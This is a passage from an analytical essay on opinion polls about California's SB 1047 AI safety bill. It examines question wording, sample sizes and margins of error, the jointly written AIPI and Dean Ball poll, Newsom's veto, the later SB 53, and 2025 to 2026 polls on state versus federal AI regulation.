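The order of the questions may have mattered more. AIPI opened its July and late August surveys with the bill, whereas Bold Decision first told people about millions of jobs AI might create. That introduction and the bill question pushed respondents in the same direction, so only a split-ballot experiment could have separated their effects.

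Most of the gap probably came from what respondents read about the bill. AIPI also presented the innovation argument, but paired it with a case for putting safety first. Given that choice, 23% wanted a less strict bill and 55% thought it was good policy as it stood. In the Chamber poll, respondents read about lost jobs and fines on startups but nothing about safety, and opposition was double that 23%.

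The difference between "voters" and "likely voters" explains little of the gap between the polls. David Binder Research also surveyed likely voters for the bill's sponsors in May, and 77% of them supported it after hearing only about its safeguards.

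## The jointly written poll, the veto and later AI polls, September 2024 to 2026

By mid-September SB 1047 was awaiting Governor Newsom's decision, and each side could dismiss the other's polls as slanted. Daniel Colson of AIPI and Dean Ball, who opposed the bill, wrote a questionnaire together to try to avoid that objection.

### The joint poll

Ball opposed the bill, though he did not object to everything in it. He explained his position after the veto on a podcast (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, 2024). His main worry was open-source AI. Once a company lets people download a model, it cannot see what they do with it, so Ball could not imagine how anyone would release much more capable open models under the bill. He also thought nobody knew what "reasonable care" would mean in practice. He liked the requirement to publish safety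 plans, and thought audits and whistleblower protections might be worth passing separately.

AIPI surveyed 1,018 likely California voters through online panels on 13 and 14 September, with a stated margin of error of 3.5 points. A random sample of this size would have been equally precise:

(0.98 / 0.035)² = 784

The same calculation gives AIPI's 1,000 July interviews an effective sample size of only about 355. AIPI listed the same weighting factors for both polls, so either its September sample was better balanced or it calculated the margin of error differently.

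The main question was about 150 words long. Colson and Ball began with the bill's full name and its main requirements, and described the new state board as a body "to regulate these AI models". They then gave the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the industry by harming open-source AI, which opponents considered essential for competition, innovation and safety research. Respondents next read the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The two arguments were 37 and 39 words long.

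The jointly written poll's wording was still imperfect. The bill's official name includes the words "Safe and Secure Innovation", which make it sound appealing. But Colson and Ball did not mention the $100 million threshold and overstated the board's power, which probably made the bill look more burdensome than it was.

Of those surveyed, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Majorities of Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%) were in favour. AIPI put "2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it" in its headline. On two further questions, the lead was smaller:

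| | Supporters' side | Opponents' side | Neither | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose the bill | 62% | 25% | 13% | +37 |
| Whose arguments they agreed with more | 54% | 28% | 18% | +26 |
| Which side they agreed with after reading who was on each | 48% | 33% | 19% | +15 |

Colson and Ball added two opposing arguments to the question on arguments: that AI laws should deal with current harms, and that long-term risks were a matter for the national government. In July, AIPI's respondents were almost as likely to agree with the supporters' arguments (57%) as to support the bill (59%). The gap between the two was larger in September, which suggests that Ball's additional arguments persuaded some people.

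The last question named prominent supporters and critics of the bill. The supporters included most of the state Legislature, the Los Angeles Times, Elon Musk, a large union and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The critics included former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, and many AI startups and investors. Support was 18 points lower than on the main question among Democrats, but only 6 points lower among Republicans. Pelosi and Breed are Democrats and Musk had become a prominent ally of the Republicans, so this fits the Public Affairs Act experiments, in which people took their cue from politicians of their own party. But support also fell by 13 points among independents, and the question added arguments about red tape and startups, so the names cannot explain the whole drop.

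Ball's involvement made it much harder to accuse AIPI of choosing wording that favored its own side. The joint poll was also a rough check on AIPI's earlier work. Respondents now learned about audits, a new board and lawsuits, yet opposition was the same as in early August and support was only 3 points lower, well within the combined margin of error of 6 points. AIPI's earlier omissions had therefore probably not inflated support by much.

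Writing the poll jointly could not improve its opt-in sample, and a question this long may have made the results even less reliable, since inattentive panel members are likely to skim it.

A fair question may also leave out the arguments that would persuade most people. Ball's argument about open-source software mattered to specialists, but it was abstract and had to compete with an argument about biological weapons. The Chamber of Commerce had focused on jobs and investment, which voters easily understand, but the joint poll's main question mentioned neither. A fair summary of the expert debate may therefore have understated how much support the bill could lose in a well-funded campaign.

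No wording can fully make up for respondents' unfamiliarity with the subject. Ball said on the podcast that much of the dispute came down to how quickly AI would become more capable and dangerous, which he called a "very academic discussion". Few respondents probably had a settled view on that.

### Other polls that September

Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's backers, hired the polling firm YouGov to survey 1,136 registered voters nationwide from 11 to 13 September. According to YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% were not sure. Respondents read almost the same description that David Binder Research used in May, with the same examples of harm and no argument against the bill. Economic Security Project Action wrote that the national results "echo" the 77% support found in May. Asking nearly the same one-sided question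 twice would be expected to produce similar results, so the match is no evidence that the question was fair.

The headline figure of 80% came from a second question, on whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill. YouGov did not offer "not sure" this time, and 20% chose "reject". If nobody changed sides, the 10% of respondents who had been unsure split eight points to two in favor of rejecting the bill. The 80% was higher than the earlier 78%, but the lead had shrunk from 66 points to 60.

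Reports of the result left out these details. Fortune (2024) reported on the day of the veto that nearly 80% of voters nationally supported the bill. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) described the bill as "supported by 80% of voters nationally". Most of those voters could not vote in California elections, although their views might have interested a governor with presidential ambitions.

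Economic Security Project Action also cited 75% support among Latino voters in California, from question 34 of a survey for the Latino Community Foundation. The firm BSP Research interviewed 902 people online and by telephone, in English or Spanish, and the margin of error was 3.3 points. Governing's *What Do California Latinos Think About AI?* confirms that all of them were Latino, so the result does not represent the whole state. The foundation did not mention SB 1047 in its announcement. It emphasized a result from a question whose wording is hard to disagree with: 8 in 10 would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported regulating AI to make it "safe, secure, and trustworthy".

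The most useful check came from three California universities with no stake in the bill. They asked about SB 1047 in a general election survey of 1,685 likely voters from 12 to 25 September. USC's *State poll* (2024) reported that 56.9% were in favour and 14.7% opposed. The release describes the bill only as requiring developers of advanced AI models to adopt safety measures. If respondents read only that description, the question was brief and somewhat favourable, but it lacked the YouGov version's list of disasters.

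| | YouGov | Joint poll | USC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,136 registered voters, national | 1,018 likely California voters | 1,685 likely California voters |
| Support | 78% | 62% | 57% |
| Oppose | 12% | 25% | 15% |
| No side | 10% | 13% | 28% |
| Support among those who took a side | 87% | 71% | 79% |

The joint poll found the most opposition of the three, presumably because respondents read an argument against the bill. Even so, a clear majority of those who took a side supported the bill. That share was 38% in the Chamber poll, the only one of these surveys to present just the opponents' case. USC also answered the complaint, reported in The Guardian, that the polls showing majority support all came from groups sympathetic to the bill. But the universities published their result on 30 September, a day too late to affect the governor's decision.

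### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give people "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether companies used a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

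Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed with Senator Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, said that safety protocols "must be adopted", and accepted that California might have to act without Congress. But he said any such law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

Many readers found Newsom's veto message hard to follow. Alan Rozenshtein, who hosted the podcast, pointed out that Newsom worried about innovation but criticized the bill for covering too few models. Ball agreed that the message was "very confusing", though he thought the governor had a point about thresholds. OpenAI had just released its o1 models, which improved their answers by using more computing power after training, and Ball said they were the most capable on the market despite apparently falling below the bill's threshold. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which published an account by anonymous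 supporters of the bill, was much harsher, doubting that anyone held the view Newsom had expressed.

Neither Newsom's veto message nor his public remarks before the veto mention polls or what voters wanted. In the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), he described standing backstage at a conference while two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign. He said the outcome of a bill like this depends on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they are. The newspaper wrote that the public "appears torn", citing a 2023 Pew figure that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, but it did not cite any of the SB 1047 polls.

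Politicians rarely admit to following polls or to ignoring them, so this silence does not prove that the surveys had no effect. But the bill's supporters came to believe that other pressures had outweighed public opinion. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* blamed donors and lobbyists, including the investor Ron Conway, who reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. Conway had given more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall in 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper also reported that Google and Facebook spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, though on dozens of measures besides SB 1047. This shows that opponents had access to the governor, but not why he vetoed the bill. He also had good reason to care about an industry that employs many Californians and pays a lot of tax.

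The case that polls moved legislators is no stronger. David Binder Research was still interviewing voters when the Senate first passed the bill by 32 to 1 on 21 May. In the final Senate vote in August, after several favourable polls and a summer of lobbying, nine senators voted against it. Astral Codex Ten suggested that popularity helped the bill through the Legislature, but it cited the joint poll, which took place two weeks after the last vote.

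### Experiments on whether officials follow opinion

Politicians may vote in line with polls because they already share their voters' views, so a match between polls and votes is weak evidence that polls influence votes. The political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested for this influence with an experiment, reported in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011). They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals before a special legislative session in 2008, then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion than colleagues who had received nothing.

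The experiment shows that polls can change votes, but under conditions that hardly applied to SB 1047. Butler and Nickerson were academics with no interest in the outcome, and they had interviewed about 150 people for each of the state's 70 House districts. California's Assembly has 80 districts, so a statewide poll of 1,000 people includes only 12 or 13 from each. The margin of error for a group that small is

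0.98 / √12.5 ≈ 28 points

An Assembly member could learn almost nothing about her own voters from AIPI's surveys. She would also have known who paid for them and would already have heard from lobbyists on both sides.

Later research gives less reason to expect officials to use such information. For *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 legislators to look at data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11% looked, and they were no better at estimating what their constituents thought.

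The fate of Wiener's next bill also suggests that public opinion was not decisive. SB 53, which he introduced in 2025, required large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. It left out SB 1047's annual audits and duty of reasonable care, which brought it close to the separate measures Ball had recommended after the veto. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that technology companies were still resisting, but less loudly than the year before. Ball estimated a roughly 75% chance that it would become law by the end of September.

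Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Americans' general attitude to AI had barely changed, with 52% telling Pew they were more concerned than excited in 2023 and 50% in 2025. The bill's contents and the strength of the opposition had changed a great deal, so they are more likely explanations for the different outcome.

### AI polling in 2025 and 2026

The next large fight was over whether states should be allowed to pass such laws at all. On 22 May 2025 the US House of Representatives approved a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. A week later, Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, released a survey of 1,022 voters by Echelon Insights. In *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), the group called the ban "reckless" and reported that 59% of respondents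 opposed it and 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI.

The 73% is instructive beside the earlier polls on SB 1047, because pollsters had already asked Californians about much the same choice in two other ways:

- **Chamber poll, August 2024:** 51% preferred federal policy and 25% state policy, with no option for both.
- **Joint poll, September 2024:** 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34% wanted only the federal government to regulate AI, to avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws.
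- **Common Sense Media poll, May 2025:** 73% of voters nationally wanted regulation at both levels.

These results are compatible, because many people may think the federal government is best placed to regulate AI, want their state to act if Congress does not, and see no harm in having both federal and state laws. Either side in the dispute over state laws could therefore cite a real majority by choosing the right question. The Senate removed the ban from the budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, but many state officials had also lobbied against it, so the vote is poor evidence that polling decided the outcome.

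By 2026 campaigners were also polling individual districts. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter rules on large technology companies, surveyed the constituents of Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from southern California. In May it reported that 56% opposed weakening California's AI laws (*TOP-PPP POLL*, 2026). A district survey gives a politician the kind of local information that Butler and Nickerson provided, but the group published the result as an attack, announcing that Obernolte's AI agenda was "underwater". It also described his position as an attempt to "weaken" protections. Supporters of federal pre-emption would more likely speak of a single national standard, and a poll using those words might well have found a different majority.

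Surveys by organisations without a bill to promote also found public support for regulating AI, but they do not confirm the detailed results of the SB 1047 polls. In Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 58% of American adults were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) found that Californians expected AI to have a large effect on their work, communities and democracy, but were anxious and uncertain about what those effects would be. People with that uncertainty can sincerely want regulation and still have no firm opinion on audits or penalties.

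One way to learn what they would think with more knowledge is a deliberative poll, in which participants read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. The organisers then compare their answers with those of a control group. This deals with the lack of knowledge far better than a 150-word question can, but it is expensive and the samples are small. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll from October 2025 on a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions about consumers. It had 202 participants nationally and 52 from Colorado, so the margins of error would be about 7 and 14 points even if both were random samples.
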